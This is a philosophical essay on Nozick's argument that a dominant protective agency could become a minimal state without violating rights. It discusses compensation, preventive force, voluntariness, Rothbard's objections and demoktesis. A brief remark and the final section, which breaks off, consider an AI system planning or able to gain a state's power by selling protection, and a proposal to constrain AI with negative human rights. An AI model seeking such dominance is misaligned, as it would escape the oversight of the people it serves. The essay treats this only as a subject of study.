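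This is also a problem for Mack's reading. A liability rule would require the agency to restore the self-sufficient man to his earlier position, however much that cost. Nozick said explicitly that his principle requires less, and that we should not treat the payment as ordinary compensation for crossing a right. So independents get weaker protection than even a liability rule would give them.

Mack's central objection survives this correction. In the seventh chapter, where Nozick argues against taxing some people to benefit others, he says that owning something means having the right to decide what happens to it, and he extends this to people's control over themselves and their labour. On that view, the government could not defend taking hours of a man's labour by saying it had fully compensated him. Even in the fourth chapter, Nozick wrote that a system which allows people to cross rights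 if they pay compensation uses persons as means. Mack adds that if rights protect us only against net losses, we have no complaint against someone who interferes with our lives for our own good and leaves us better off, though Nozick firmly opposed such paternalism.

### The argument for taxation

If rights are only liability-rule claims, Nozick may also have justified more of the state than he intended. Mack's argument starts from the fact that police protect people who have not paid them. If my neighbours hire guards, burglars avoid our street and I benefit too, so I have a reason to refuse to contribute. When many people reason like this, voluntary bargaining cannot raise enough money. But on a liability-rule view, an agency may take my money without my consent if it compensates me, and it can compensate me with the protection itself. If it takes 300 and I value the lower risk of crime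 at 350, I have no complaint. Most people do not dread an ordinary tax the way they dread a broken arm, so fear is not a reason to prohibit it.

This argument would justify an ordinary, tax-funded minimal state, the kind of state Rothbard condemned. Mack asked Nozick around 1980 whether he had foreseen the argument, and Nozick said he had not.

Nozick could have replied that he allowed people to act without consent only when something other than a refusal prevents agreement, and a man who will not pay for guards has been asked and has refused. This is a good reply in a village, where a collector can speak to everyone. It is weaker in a large city, because bargaining separately with a million people, each hoping that the others will pay, is very expensive, and Nozick accepted expense as a reason to act without consent. The argument for the tax also fails for anyone who values the protection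 at less than the tax, unless he gets the difference back. A pacifist who wants no armed protection would need a full refund.

The reply about refusal creates a problem for Nozick's own ban. The agency knows who the independents are and could ask each of them to give up private enforcement. If they refuse, Nozick cannot justify the ban by citing the cost of bargaining. He can rely only on the claim that they have nothing productive to sell, which assumes that their methods threaten the clients' rights.

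### If only consent will do

Suppose that property rules protect all rights, as the seventh chapter implies. If the agency's clients have a right not to be punished on the evidence of tea leaves, the agency may stop Dan in their defence, just as I may stop a man from playing Russian roulette on me. Mack observes that no question of compensation would then seem to arise. The agency would owe Dan nothing for enforcing its ban, so it would have no duty to go beyond an ultraminimal state. If the clients have no such right, Dan may punish a thief by whatever method he likes as long as he gets the right person, and the agency needs his agreement before it can stop him.

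Nozick's transition to the minimal state therefore needs Dan's claim to be strong enough to earn him a payment but too weak to give him a veto. The epileptic driver is the best evidence that such claims exist, since many people would agree that society may keep him off the road and that it owes him something for doing so. But we usually imagine a legislature making that decision. It is less obvious that a group of neighbours with no authority over him may take his car keys and give him money for taxis.

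The case for a veto is stronger for people who are not dangerous. The agency may shut down a small firm whose methods are reliable because the firm has not yet proved them reliable. Mack notes that Nozick never said what such a firm should receive. The firm has threatened nobody's rights, so the argument about unproductive exchange does not apply, and it seems entitled to name its own price. The same is true of a victim who clearly saw who attacked him.

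Roark imagines a world of twelve people, eleven of whom agree that a woman called Tina should decide who may use force. The twelfth refuses. If rights may be crossed only with consent, the eleven can argue with him, offer him money or stop dealing with him, and they can defend themselves if he attacks them. But they may not forbid him to enforce his own rights, however much they pay him in compensation. An agency whose clients make up 99% of a territory's people is in the same position. It can be far stronger than everyone else and buy out most of the remaining independents, but it may not forbid those who refuse to sell from enforcing their own rights.

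## Whether anyone may stop an agency before it dominates

People who do not want to live under a dominant agency would do better to act against it early, while it is still one firm among several. Nozick saw that his argument might seem to permit this. If people may use force to protect themselves from unreliable punishment, perhaps they may also use it to protect themselves from a neighbour who is becoming too strong. But this reasoning would permit too much. An independent could use it to forbid everyone else to join an agency, and no state would ever arise. The dominant agency could use it to stop its clients from leaving, close down new rivals, and break up any alliance of smaller firms that might together defeat it.

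Outsiders do face a danger when other people unite for protection. Locke held that people who unite for their own security do no injury to the freedom of the rest. But Nozick pointed out in a note that the rest may keep all their rights and still become less able to defend them. Locke himself wrote elsewhere that being exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others is much worse than being exposed to that of 100,000 separate men.

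### Why joining pays

Nozick began with a game between two people, here called Ann and Ben. Each can join a protective agency or stay out, and each can let the other join or try to prevent it. In each pair of numbers, the first is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's. Nozick warned against taking the exact gaps between the numbers too seriously.

| | Ben joins and lets Ann join | Ben joins and tries to stop Ann | Ben stays out |
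|---|---|---|---|
| Ann joins and lets Ben join | 5, 5 | 4, 6 | 10, 0 |
| Ann joins and tries to stop Ben | 6, 4 | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |
| Ann stays out | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | *x*, *x* |

If neither joins, they remain in a state of nature without agencies, which is worth *x* to each. Someone who stays out and tries to stop the other from joining does no better than someone who simply stays out, so the table does not list that choice separately.

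Ann's best choice is to join and try to stop Ben. If he joins too, this gets her 6 or 5, depending on whether he tries to stop her. She would get 5 or 4 by joining and letting him join, and nothing by staying out. If Ben stays out, she gets 10 by joining and *x* by staying out. So as long as *x* is less than 10, she should join whatever he does. Ben reasons the same way, so they end up with 5 each.

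If life without agencies is worth only 3 to each of them, both have gained by joining. But if it is worth 7, the figure Nozick used, both would have been better off if neither had joined. They face a prisoner's dilemma whenever that value, *x*, is between 5 and 10. The bad outcome here is the state, which political writers often recommend as the way out of such dilemmas.

An anarchist who understands this may want to force everyone to stay out of protective agencies. If he acts alone, he will face organised opponents and almost certainly lose. He therefore needs allies, but a group strong enough to keep everybody else out of protective agencies is more or less a protective agency itself. Its neighbours would then have good reason to organise against it, so any serious attempt to enforce the best outcome, in which nobody joins an agency, leads people to form agencies.

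The dilemma also remains if Ann and Ben both believe it is wrong to stop the other from joining. They now choose only between joining peacefully and staying out. Joining still gets Ann 5 instead of nothing if Ben joins, and 10 instead of 7 if he does not. The same is true for Ben, so two people who respect each other's rights still end up with 5 each when they could have had 7 each by staying out.

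They might do better if they faced the choice every year and each threatened to join for good as soon as the other did. Ann would gain 3 in the year she joined and lose 2 in every later year, so she would stay out if she cared enough about the future. But the threat works only if Ben can still join on equal terms a year later. If Ann's agency has used that year to become dominant, he can't, and she keeps getting 10 every year.

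The game shows why Ann would want to stop Ben from joining, but not whether she may. It seems unfair for her to forbid him to do what she is doing herself. Nozick considered the reply that Ann knows her own intentions better than Ben's, so she can be more confident that she would not abuse a dominant position than that he would not, but Ben can say the same about her. Nozick found this argument messy and asked instead whether preventing someone from joining is itself wrong.

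### Acts that are harmless so far

Nozick looked for an answer in the ethics of war. On the usual view, a country may strike first if its neighbour is about to attack, or has announced that it will attack once its army is ready. It may not strike just because its neighbour is growing stronger and might attack one day.

Nozick denied that probability explains the difference. Suppose neutral experts put the chance that a growing country will attack its neighbour within ten years at 20%. He thought this would not entitle the neighbour to attack. Now suppose the country has built a device with a 20% chance of conquering the neighbour and an 80% chance of doing nothing. The country is committed to using it within a week, and the countdown has begun. In this case, he thought the neighbour may attack, or threaten to attack unless the country dismantles the device within two days. He thought the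 neighbour would be entitled to defend itself even if the country were spinning a roulette wheel with a one-in-forty chance of inflicting a war.

In his view, the test is whether someone still has to decide to do wrong. Once the countdown has begun, the neighbour's fate depends on the device. A country that is merely growing stronger will do no harm unless its leaders later decide to attack, which they may never do.

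Nozick therefore proposed, somewhat tentatively, that if an act is harmless unless the person doing it makes a further major decision to do wrong, others may prohibit it only when it is a planned prelude to that wrong. He also considered stricter rules. One would let people forbid only the last wrong decision needed for the harm, and another would make them wait until the last clear point at which that decision can be reversed. He did not choose among these rules, because all of them protect people who join an agency or strengthen their own.

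An independent who punishes people on the evidence of tea leaves is more like the country with the device. His method endangers the innocent without any further decision to do wrong, so the agency may stop him. But it may not stop its clients from leaving or its rivals from growing, and nobody may stop the agency itself from growing. Nozick thought this was enough to show that his argument did not prove too much. He did not provide a deeper theory of why a future decision should matter so much.

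In a note, Nozick describes a nation that forbids a weaker one to arm, annexes it, and claims that the protection it now provides compensates the citizens for the ban. He leaves readers to explain why this excuse fails, though it sounds uncomfortably like what the dominant agency does to independents. His principle suggests that the cases differ because acquiring weapons does no harm unless the weaker nation later decides to attack, whereas the agency stops people from using a method that is already dangerous. But this answer works only if the agency bans just the use of that method and doesn't disarm independents in advance, as the stronger nation did to the weaker one.

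### When waiting means it is too late

Nozick acknowledged that if people must wait until a growing agency violates someone's rights, they may by then be too weak to resist. He replied that if the agency has good reasons for growing and has not committed itself to any later wrong, it is "not absurd" to say that others must leave it alone, even though this weakens them. This is a very modest claim, and it does not explain why their later helplessness should matter so little.

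A difference in timing also weakens his comparison between the two countries. The probability is the same, but one neighbour has ten years to arm, find allies and negotiate, while the other has a week. Suppose the growing country will become invulnerable next week and will then have a 20% chance of attacking. It still has to make a wrong decision before anyone suffers, but it is much harder to insist that its neighbour must wait. People facing an agency that is about to become dominant are in a similar position.

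The best defence of Nozick's principle rests on what makes someone a legitimate target. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, imagines a man who will become temporarily paralysed in about a week. An enemy plans to kill him while he is helpless and has written out the details in a diary. The police do not believe the man, and only one hospital can keep him alive. McMahan thinks the man may kill his enemy now. The approaching paralysis makes early action necessary, but the enemy is a legitimate target because he has begun to carry out a plan. Nozick's exception for planned preludes covers this case.

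In another of McMahan's examples, a five-year-old boy has a rare combination of genes that gives him a more than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. He torments animals but has committed no crime. McMahan thinks other people may be permitted to keep the boy away from them, but that this would wrong him and they would owe him compensation and as normal a life as possible. So McMahan agrees with Nozick that a high probability of future harm does not make a person liable to attack. But unlike Nozick's principle, his view allows that the need to protect the innocent may sometimes be great enough to justify wronging someone.

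A growing agency with no plan to violate rights is more like the boy than the man with the diary. Even if its owners plan to become dominant, this makes no difference under Nozick's principle, because he does not count dominance as a wrong. The same would be true of an AI system with that plan. Anyone who wants to stop the owners by force must therefore argue that the danger is great enough to override their rights. In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis on Nozick, Rabinowitz (1978) wondered whether an anarchist could argue this way. Nozick had left open whether rights still hold when respecting them would lead to catastrophe, and an anarchist may believe that states tend to end in catastrophe. But the anarchist would need good evidence that this particular agency is likely to end that way, and that attacking it would not lead to something just as bad.

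An agency loses some of its protection against attack once it has done wrong. McMahan argues that a person can become liable to preventive attack by committing an offence that increases the danger of a worse one. An example is a violent husband who holds his wife captive, even if the captivity alone would not justify killing him. Similarly, an agency that unjustly shuts down a reliable rival becomes harder to resist, so others could reasonably use more force against it than the closure alone would justify.

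Evidence of a plan is often disputed, as it was when Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. The reactor would have harmed nobody unless Iraq later decided to build and use a bomb. Israel attacked before the reactor became active because destroying it afterwards would have released radioactive material. McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that the attack was legitimate. He points out that Iraq had little need for nuclear electricity, given its oil, and that an official newspaper had said the reactor was meant for use against Israel. A growing agency may leave much less evidence, and people who fear it will be tempted to find a plan where there isn't one.

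### How far others would allow prevention

Writers on war disagree about when fear justifies force. According to Clough and Stiltner (2007), in *On the Importance of a Drawn Sword*, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius resisted treating fear of an enemy's intentions as a ground for attack. Immanuel Kant took nearly the opposite view. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he described standing armies as a continuing threat to other states and a cause of war. Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* reads him as holding that in a state of nature, any growth in a country's relative power, even financial power, gives its neighbours a right to attack first. If individuals had the same right, they could attack an agency as soon as it began to grow stronger than its rivals.

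The philosopher Randall Dipert defends some preventive wars and thinks most intuitions against them come from doubts about what anyone can know. This is a serious challenge to Nozick, who thought he had ruled out that explanation by making the probabilities equal. We may not believe the experts who put the chance of an attack at 20%, since predicting what a government will decide in ten years is harder than testing how often a device works. If so, Nozick's distinction may be a useful rule for people who are bad at predicting one another's decisions, rather than a basic moral truth.

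There is still a good reason to want such a rule. McMahan notes that the United States justified its 2003 war against Iraq by citing Iraq's supposed weapons, its recent wars and its threats, and that Iraq could have made the same argument against the United States. A right to attack a growing agency has the same defect. The people who arm themselves to use it become a threat to the agency, so each side could claim the right to strike first.

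One remedy is to let a common body decide when preventive force is justified. John Lango discusses a proposal of this kind for states, made by the political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane. In a state of nature, though, a body that could stop the strongest agency would have to be stronger than that agency. An anarchist who wants to force everyone to stay out of agencies has a similar problem, since he would need a powerful organisation to do it.

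### Power that nobody abuses

Philosophers known as republicans hold that a person is unfree when someone else has unchecked power over him, even if that power is never used. On this view, an agency can do harm before it misuses its power. Prospect's *Just freedom* describes an example that Philip Pettit, the best-known republican, takes from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald has enormous power over his wife Nora but denies her nothing. Pettit thinks Nora is unfree because she can do as she likes only while Torvald allows it. Since 1997 he has called the freedom she lacks "non-domination".

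This undermines Nozick's distinction between the two countries. If domination is itself a harm, an agency can cause it without making any wrong decision, just by signing up customers until nobody can resist it. Its growth is then like the countdown, because the harm will occur unless someone interferes.

Nozick would deny that being in someone's power violates a right. His rights forbid acts such as assault and theft, and an agency that merely grows commits none. An individualist anarchist who accepts the same list of rights has to agree with him. Redefining freedom would not settle the dispute over being in someone's power. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) compares his own view with that of Niko Kolodny, who also objects to having another individual as a master but does not tie this objection closely to freedom. Someone could therefore accept Nozick's account of freedom and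 still think people have a serious complaint against a dominant agency.

Republicans must also say who may stop a growing agency. Beaumont, in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, attributes to John Stuart Mill the view that just and non-arbitrary coercion can prevent people from dominating others without dominating them. That is plausible when the coercion comes from a court that applies known rules and answers to the people it governs. In a state of nature, the agency's opponents would be another armed group that answers to nobody, and if they won, everyone else would be in their power. So republicans have a good reason to want some control over the agency, but it is much less clear that they may attack it.

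### What people may do without force

Nozick's principle leaves people free to refuse to buy protection. He considered whether a population of anarchists who had heard his story might all refuse, for fear that the state would become a "Frankenstein monster". He thought they would probably fail, because each person is safer as a client, especially once others have joined, and no single refusal will prevent the state. He admitted that some people would refuse anyway, such as strict pacifists, misanthropes, and members of religions that forbid buying protection, so he limited his prediction to people who are willing to use force in self-defence and to hire others to do so. A sufficiently stubborn anarchist might be another exception, and each added exception makes the prediction less informative.

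A boycott puts more pressure on the agency's clients, because other people refuse to trade with them. Suppose everyone in a town trades equally with everyone else. If the agency has 10% of the residents and everyone else joins the boycott, each client loses 90% of his trading partners and each boycotter loses 10%. Once the agency has 80% of the residents, each client loses 20% and each boycotter loses 80%. Boycotters therefore lose little trade while the agency is small, but few people will see a reason to start a boycott at that stage. Each boycotter would also gain by trading secretly with clients while the others continued the boycott.

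People can also support a rival, since Nozick's principle forbids the dominant agency to stop smaller ones from growing or combining. But customers of a weaker agency accept worse protection now for a balance of power that benefits everyone, including those who did not help maintain it. Rabinowitz doubted that new rivals would appear at all once an agency was well established. They would need expensive courts and investigators to match it, and their founders would risk the agency judging their methods unreliable and banning them.

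Finally, customers can ask for contracts that require the agency to split in two when it serves 40% of the population, or to let an outside panel hear complaints against it. An agency that never violates rights would keep such a promise even if nobody could force it to, so this is a better safeguard against a scrupulous agency than against an ordinary one. But the agency can refuse. A firm that agrees to stay small also offers less protection than a rival that does not, so customers who insist on the condition may end up switching to the rival.

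A dominant agency can set its own conditions for protection. Rabinowitz imagined it telling clients to give up Catholicism or donate a tenth of their income to the poor if they wanted to stay protected. On Nozick's account, this would violate nobody's rights, because anyone could refuse and become an independent. The value of that choice depends on how well independents are protected. Rabinowitz complained that Nozick never said whether they could have a lawyer, appeal against a verdict or call the agency's clients as witnesses, or how much the agency would spend on investigating their complaints. The agency can demand more from its clients if it offers independents less. Rabinowitz proposed giving everyone a right to a say in the rules, but Nozick's state of nature contains no such right. Clients would have to bargain for one before the agency became dominant, while they could still switch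 to a competitor.

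## Whether a history without violations gives the agency authority

Suppose the agency attracted its clients honestly, stopped only independents whose methods endangered people, and compensated those independents for the ban. Then it wronged no one in becoming dominant. That does not settle whether it may use force now or whether anyone has a duty to obey it.

A passer-by may use force to pull a mugger off his victim, whatever the passer-by has done in the past, but nobody has to obey him afterwards. States claim much more than this. According to *Kantian-Republicanism* (Elijah, 2025), they claim that they can impose binding moral obligations on other people and enforce them with violence, which ordinary people cannot do.

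Nozick claimed only that the agency is entitled to use the powers its clients have given it, not that it is entitled to be the dominant agency. He compared it to a restaurant, which may serve and bill customers who choose to eat there but was never entitled to their business.

Nozick looked for reasons why people might still think the dominant agency had some special standing. A victim may choose who collects compensation for him, so an agency with 9,900 clients in a town of 10,000 may collect for 9,900 people, while an independent may collect only for himself. Punishment is harder to assign, because a thief owes his victim compensation but does not owe him the punishment. If anyone may punish, sadists might rush to do it first, or the thief might have a friend punish him lightly before anyone else can. Nozick therefore considered whether everyone holds the right to punish jointly. If so,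 the agency has the best claim to exercise it, since it acts for 9,900 people and leaves out 100, whereas an independent leaves out 9,999. But this would be the only joint right in his state of nature, and it would contradict his starting assumption that victims could punish on their own authority.

In *De facto monopolies and the justification of the state*, Ralf Bader accepts that Nozick's state can be justified in claiming a monopoly on coercion even though it has no authority and its citizens have no obligation to obey. An obligation to obey would be a duty to do whatever the agency ordered because the agency had ordered it. Bader argues that such a duty is implausible without consent. An independent has a duty not to steal, but he owes it to the owners and would owe it to them even if there were no agency. If the agency orders him to carry an identity card, he does nothing wrong by refusing.

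Clients are in a different position because they have signed a contract. How much obedience they owe depends partly on how freely they signed it.

### When a choice is voluntary

Nozick explained voluntary choice with an example about marriage. Twenty-six women and twenty-six men all want to marry. The men all rank the women in the same order, from A, the most desirable, to Z, and the women all rank the men from A′ to Z′. A and A′ choose to marry each other. B would have preferred A′, but he is already married, so she marries B′. This continues down the list until Z and Z′ can only marry each other or stay single. Each would have preferred any of the other twenty-five. Nozick held that Z and Z′ still marry voluntarily, because everyone who narrowed their options had a right to do so.

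Nozick's general rule is that natural facts never make a choice non-voluntary, and other people's actions do so only if those people had no right to act as they did. He applied this to a worker who must take a bad job or starve, and concluded that the worker takes the job voluntarily if everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights.

The example shows that Z has no complaint against A, who did not have to leave A′ available for her. But having no complaint against anyone may not be enough to make a person's choice voluntary. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that it is not, using two cases about footpaths. In the first, a villager has a right of way across a farmer's land, and the farmer wrongly fences it off. In the second, a villager has always crossed another farmer's land, but only because the farmer tolerated it, and the farmer now puts up a fence for good reasons. On Nozick's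 view, only the first villager is forced to take another route. Cohen thought it obvious that both are. He added that Nozick's view implies that a justly convicted murderer is not forced to stay in prison.

Cohen also thought this definition made it circular to defend private property by appealing to freedom. If people count as free whenever nobody violates their property rights, we need to know what those rights are before we can say who is free.

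The philosopher Serena Olsaretti proposed a different test. On her account, a choice is non-voluntary if a person makes it *because* she has no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard such as basic needs. Olsaretti imagined a woman who is free to leave her desert city but would die on the way out, and thought that she stays there non-voluntarily. A second woman lives in a city surrounded by an electric fence and could not leave if she tried. Olsaretti thought she stays voluntarily, because the city has everything she could want and she has no wish to leave. By this test, Z and Z′ might marry voluntarily, since single life is usually acceptable, but the worker who would otherwise starve does not take the job voluntarily.

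### Someone with one protector left to hire

Ruth belonged to a small agency that closed after most of its clients left. The only remaining agency forbids her to punish its clients by her own methods, so she joins it.

On Nozick's definition, Ruth signs voluntarily if everyone who narrowed her options acted within their rights. The ban helped narrow them, so we have to decide whether it was permissible before we can call her contract voluntary, and we cannot then use the contract to show that the ban was permissible. Cohen objected to a larger version of this circular reasoning. If Ruth's own methods were reliable and the agency stopped her anyway, she did not sign voluntarily even by Nozick's standard.

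Cohen would say that Ruth has to hire the agency in the same sense that the second villager has to walk around the field, even if nobody has wronged her. On Olsaretti's account, whether Ruth hires it voluntarily depends partly on how dangerous her life would be as an independent. If she is poor enough for the agency to owe her compensation, she may be reasonably safe without a full policy. Otherwise she must buy one or live undefended. If she signs only because living undefended would be too dangerous, her choice is non-voluntary.

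A non-voluntary agreement can still create permissions and obligations. A patient who will die without an operation has no acceptable alternative, yet her consent permits the surgeon to operate, and she owes the surgeon a reasonable fee. Ruth's signature can likewise permit the agency to act for her and oblige her to pay for its work. But it can hardly oblige her to follow whatever rules the agency later adds, such as the religious conditions Rabinowitz imagined. So even among clients, most might owe the agency only limited obedience.

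In *Nozick and the Minimal State*, published by Mises Wire, David Gordon asks why anyone would stay out if people flock to the strongest agency. If everyone joined, the agency would have no one to forbid or compensate, and it would be a private firm with the whole population as clients. Gordon thinks Nozick needs a substantial number of people to stay out. A handful would be enough, since even one independent raises the question of whether the agency may stop him. But Gordon is right that the more successful the agency is, the more its authority depends on contracts that people signed when they had no other agency to choose.

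### Histories that never happened

Murray Rothbard objected, in the chapter reprinted in Mises Daily, that no state had arisen in the way Nozick described, and that every state whose origin we know began in violence and conquest. He quoted Thomas Paine, who thought the first king was probably "the principal ruffian of some restless gang". Rothbard argued that if Nozick's account justifies only states that arose without violating anyone's rights, it justifies no existing state, so Nozick should join the anarchists in calling for the abolition of all of them and then wait to see whether a minimal state appears.

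Rothbard also denied that a history without rights violations would oblige anyone today to obey the agency. He thought people can transfer property by contract but cannot give up control of their own will, let alone their descendants'. On this view, a client may owe the agency unpaid fees, but she cannot bind herself to obey it for life.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Mack cites a 1979 essay by Ellen Frankel Paul and discusses a case which suggests that Rothbard put too much weight on origins. In this case, violent men seize a powerful apparatus of coercion that others built through years of murder and plunder. They then convert to libertarianism and from that day use their power only to stop people from violating rights. Mack thinks we should judge this state mainly by how it behaves now.

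This is persuasive as a claim about when the converts may use force. If they rescue someone from a kidnapper, the kidnapper cannot complain about how they got their weapons. But the converts may still owe a great deal to the people their predecessors robbed, and behaving well does not by itself give them a right to be obeyed.

The philosopher A. John Simmons's distinction between justification and legitimacy explains much of this disagreement. In his sense, a state is justified if having one is morally acceptable and better than having none, and legitimate if it has a right to impose duties on particular people and make them comply. Legitimacy depends on the state's actual dealings with those people, which for Simmons means whether they consented. A good dentist may benefit a town, but this does not make everyone there her patient or entitle her to bill them all. The converted plunderers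 could therefore run a justified state that has no legitimacy.

At the start of his book, Nozick gives three ways to justify a state: showing that it would be better than the best anarchy one could realistically hope for, that it would arise without any impermissible steps, or that it would be an improvement if it arose. Lind, in *The Failure of Nozick's Invisible-Hand Justification of the Political State*, points out that these are alternatives and that Nozick relies almost entirely on the second.

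That choice makes Rothbard's objection harder to dismiss. If a state is better than anarchy, that is a reason to keep it however it began. But a thief does not come to own a painting because he could have bought it, and it is similarly hard to see why a state with a violent past should gain authority because another state could have arisen peacefully.

### What unjustly formed states should become

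In *Counterfactual justifications of the state* (2017), Bader reads Nozick's argument as different from the usual ones, which appeal to what people would agree to, the good a state does, or how it actually arose. As Mack summarises it, Bader starts from stolen property, where justice requires us to move from the present distribution towards the one that would have existed without theft. He applies the same reasoning to institutions. Where violations of rights have shaped a government, justice requires us to turn it into the kind of institution that would have arisen without them. If that is a minimal state, existing states must shrink to become minimal.

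On this view, an imaginary history can help justify an existing state. The converted plunderers should compensate surviving victims, but nobody has to dismantle their state, because it is already the kind that would have arisen justly.

However, Bader's argument depends on both Nozick's moral claims and his prediction. To know what existing states should become, we have to know what *would* have arisen, not just that a minimal state *could* have arisen. Whether one agency would have dominated depends on how cheaply agencies could have settled their disputes, and the evidence on that is weak. If several agencies would have survived, Bader's principle would require governments to break themselves up into competing firms, which is what Rothbard wanted. The principle might even require different arrangements in different countries.

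With property, if someone took a goat yesterday, we know what he should give back. But Mack notes that we would need a highly elaborate theory to say who owes what for injustices committed 50 or 200 years ago, and he suggests that we should perhaps let some of them go. It is even harder to work out what political institutions a country would have had after centuries without conquest. Bader's principle may be right, but it gives us little practical guidance unless we have other reasons to think that one kind of institution would have prevailed.

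### The tale of demoktesis

Nozick told a second story in which a series of apparently permissible steps leads to an unattractive result. In a minimal state, some people who want more money begin to sell shares in themselves. They sell separate rights, such as the right to decide what job they will do, what drugs they may take or whom they must fight. At first their friends buy the shares as a joke. Then serious investors appear, and some sellers come under the control of one person or a small group. People who sell later protect themselves by limiting how many of their shares anyone may own.

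In Nozick's story, ownership of rights over people gradually spreads until they spend most of their time at shareholders' meetings, voting on matters such as one another's hairstyles. To fix this, they hold a great convention and trade shares for three days, until everyone owns exactly one share in each right over every person, including themselves. One general meeting can then make rules for everybody. Nozick called the result "demoktesis", or ownership of the people, by the people and for the people.

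To join a society of *N* people, a newcomer divides the ownership of himself into *N* shares, gives them all up, and receives one share in each of the *N* people. The trade looks even because he ends up with *N* × 1/*N* = 1 whole ownership, the amount he started with. But in a society of 10,000, he now has only one vote in 10,000 on how he may live.

If sales like these had really produced a democracy, Nozick's principles would imply that it was just. He wrote that a society with a just history is itself just, and that the position of people controlled by a few investors is intolerable to some but not unjust. But he denied that an imaginary series of sales can justify actual democracies. A story that depends on everyone agreeing to limit his own rights gives nobody a reason to impose those limits on a real person who would not agree.

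In Nozick's view, the minimal state is different because the account of how it arises does not require anyone to consent to the state as a whole, and everyone ends with the same rights they started with. He therefore thought that even if a minimal state arose unjustly, we should be willing to keep it once we had corrected particular injustices, and to let people turn it into whatever they liked.

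This is a real difference if the dominant agency forbids only what people had no right to do. But if it stops independents whose methods are reliable, it also limits rights they never gave up. Near the end of the tale, some people buy land inside the corporation's territory and ask to live there without joining. The corporation's supporters reply that this would be too chaotic. Nozick makes the reply sound absurd, and a careful independent would have the same complaint against the agency as these landowners have against the corporation.

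### Whether each step was reasonable

In Mises Wire, Gordon argues that Nozick wanted to show both that nobody's rights were violated and that each step was reasonable for the people who took it. Suppose someone uses high-pressure tactics to persuade all their neighbours to give up all their property, without violating any rights. The absence of rights violations would be a poor defence of the result, because some of the neighbours have probably acted against their own interests. Nozick supports this reading when he writes that we would think no better of an institution on learning that a just process would have produced it, if the process needed despicable people to carry it out.

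Gordon's test gives a reason to prefer the minimal state. A client who hires an agency gets safety for a fee, whereas someone who sells the right to choose his own job because selling shares in oneself has become a fad is foolish.

But the later steps towards demoktesis are less foolish. Once everyone else has joined, a person who stays out has no vote on rules that affect almost everyone he deals with, so joining may be the sensible choice. Sensible choices can also lead to an outcome that nobody wanted, as they do for Ann and Ben in Nozick's game about joining an agency. If that game describes the rise of the agency, its clients acted as reasonably as the last shareholders did, and with a similar result.

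The better contrast is that a client of the minimal state still decides where to work and what to read, while a shareholder in the great corporation does not. However, an agency with no serious competitors could add more and more conditions to its contracts until this contrast disappeared. Nozick could not object that nobody may sell such rights, since he thought a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. Rothbard could object to even the first sale, because he held that no one can give up his will by contract.

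### An agency without elections

Mack's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Nozick's minimal state as more like a business than a government. It has executives, a board, shareholders and clients, but no legislature, parties or elections. Competitors keep an ordinary business in check, but Mack points out that an agency with enough competition to keep its prices low and its service good would have too much competition to be a state. Without that competition, we would expect some political or constitutional check, and Nozick never mentions one.

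Nozick denied that people have a right to a say in decisions that greatly affect them. If four men propose to a woman, her answer may change all their lives, but none of them gets a vote on it. When the conductor Arturo Toscanini thought about retiring, the musicians whose jobs depended on him had no right to decide the matter. Similarly, people who move to a privately owned town have only the say in running it that the owner has granted them.

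These examples are convincing because the woman and Toscanini are making decisions about their own lives, whereas the agency decides whom to lock up. Nozick would answer that the agency has no right to lock up innocent people, whether or not anyone votes on it. But the agency and its prisoner will often disagree about whether he is innocent, so somebody must be able to correct the agency if it is wrong. A vote could help do that even if nobody has a basic right to one.

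Nozick thought that a vote does little for the voter. In his "Tale of the Slave", a brutal master owns you and 10,000 others, and he becomes kinder by stages. He lets his slaves work in the city and takes three-sevenths of their wages. Next he lets the 10,000 others decide together how to treat everyone, including you. Finally they let you vote too, though your vote matters only if the others are exactly tied. Nozick asks at what point you stopped being a slave, which is hard to answer for anyone who thinks that voting makes people free. But even if your vote does not free you, you and the others can together dismiss a cruel overseer. The agency's clients cannot dismiss its executives, and its shareholders may not want to if cruelty is profitable.

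The shareholders may also change. Davidson asked what would stop criminals or foreign enemies from conquering the state by buying a controlling interest in it. He added that managers could bet against the company's shares before announcing that it would protect more people at its own expense. The agency could limit how many shares one person may hold, as the later sellers do in Nozick's tale of demoktesis, but Nozick noted that such restrictions make shares less valuable.

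Decent managers are not much of a substitute for formal checks, because even honest managers will be biased towards their agency when someone complains about it. Lind complains that Nozick assumes people are generally moral when he needs the agency to pay compensation, but describes them as vengeful and biased when he explains why they need protection. Lind thinks generally moral people would not need agencies at all. This goes too far, since honest people can easily be biased in their own favour.

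Nozick's principles provide one legal check on the agency. Its staff have no special immunity if they violate someone's rights, and it has unlimited liability to people who never agreed to deal with it. These rules are stricter than those many governments apply to themselves, but a victim can use them only if some court can enforce a judgment against the agency, which is the strongest power in the territory.

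Mack replies that agencies might limit their own power in order to win customers. While several agencies are competing, people will worry about what the winner might do later, and an agency can reassure them by accepting something like a constitution. It might promise public trials, for example, or deposit money with a trustee, who would pay clients if it broke its word. These promises would be part of its contracts when it became dominant, and new shareholders would inherit them.

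Clients who join later might benefit too, since the agency would find it inconvenient to run its courts under two sets of rules. Independents, however, have no contract with the agency. Its clients could insist on fair treatment for independents, but the clients would have to pay for it through higher fees. The agency may therefore have the weakest incentive to accept binding limits on how it treats the people it stops by force, who never agreed to its power.

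## An AI that keeps its constraints and sells protection

Nozick's agencies employ people, who may be biased or greedy even when they mean well. An AI system might follow side constraints more strictly than any human firm. If it sold protection, could it gain a state's power without violating those constraints?

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, proposed limits of roughly this kind. They proposed separating an AI's goals from the limits on how it pursues them, and basing those limits on widely accepted negative human rights, such as the right to life and the protection of property. The AI would predict which of its plans might violate such a right and discard them before acting. An act would count as respecting human rights if a particular system of legal adjudication would judge that it does. That system would hear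 only a small minority of cases, and the AI would learn to predict how it would rule in the rest.

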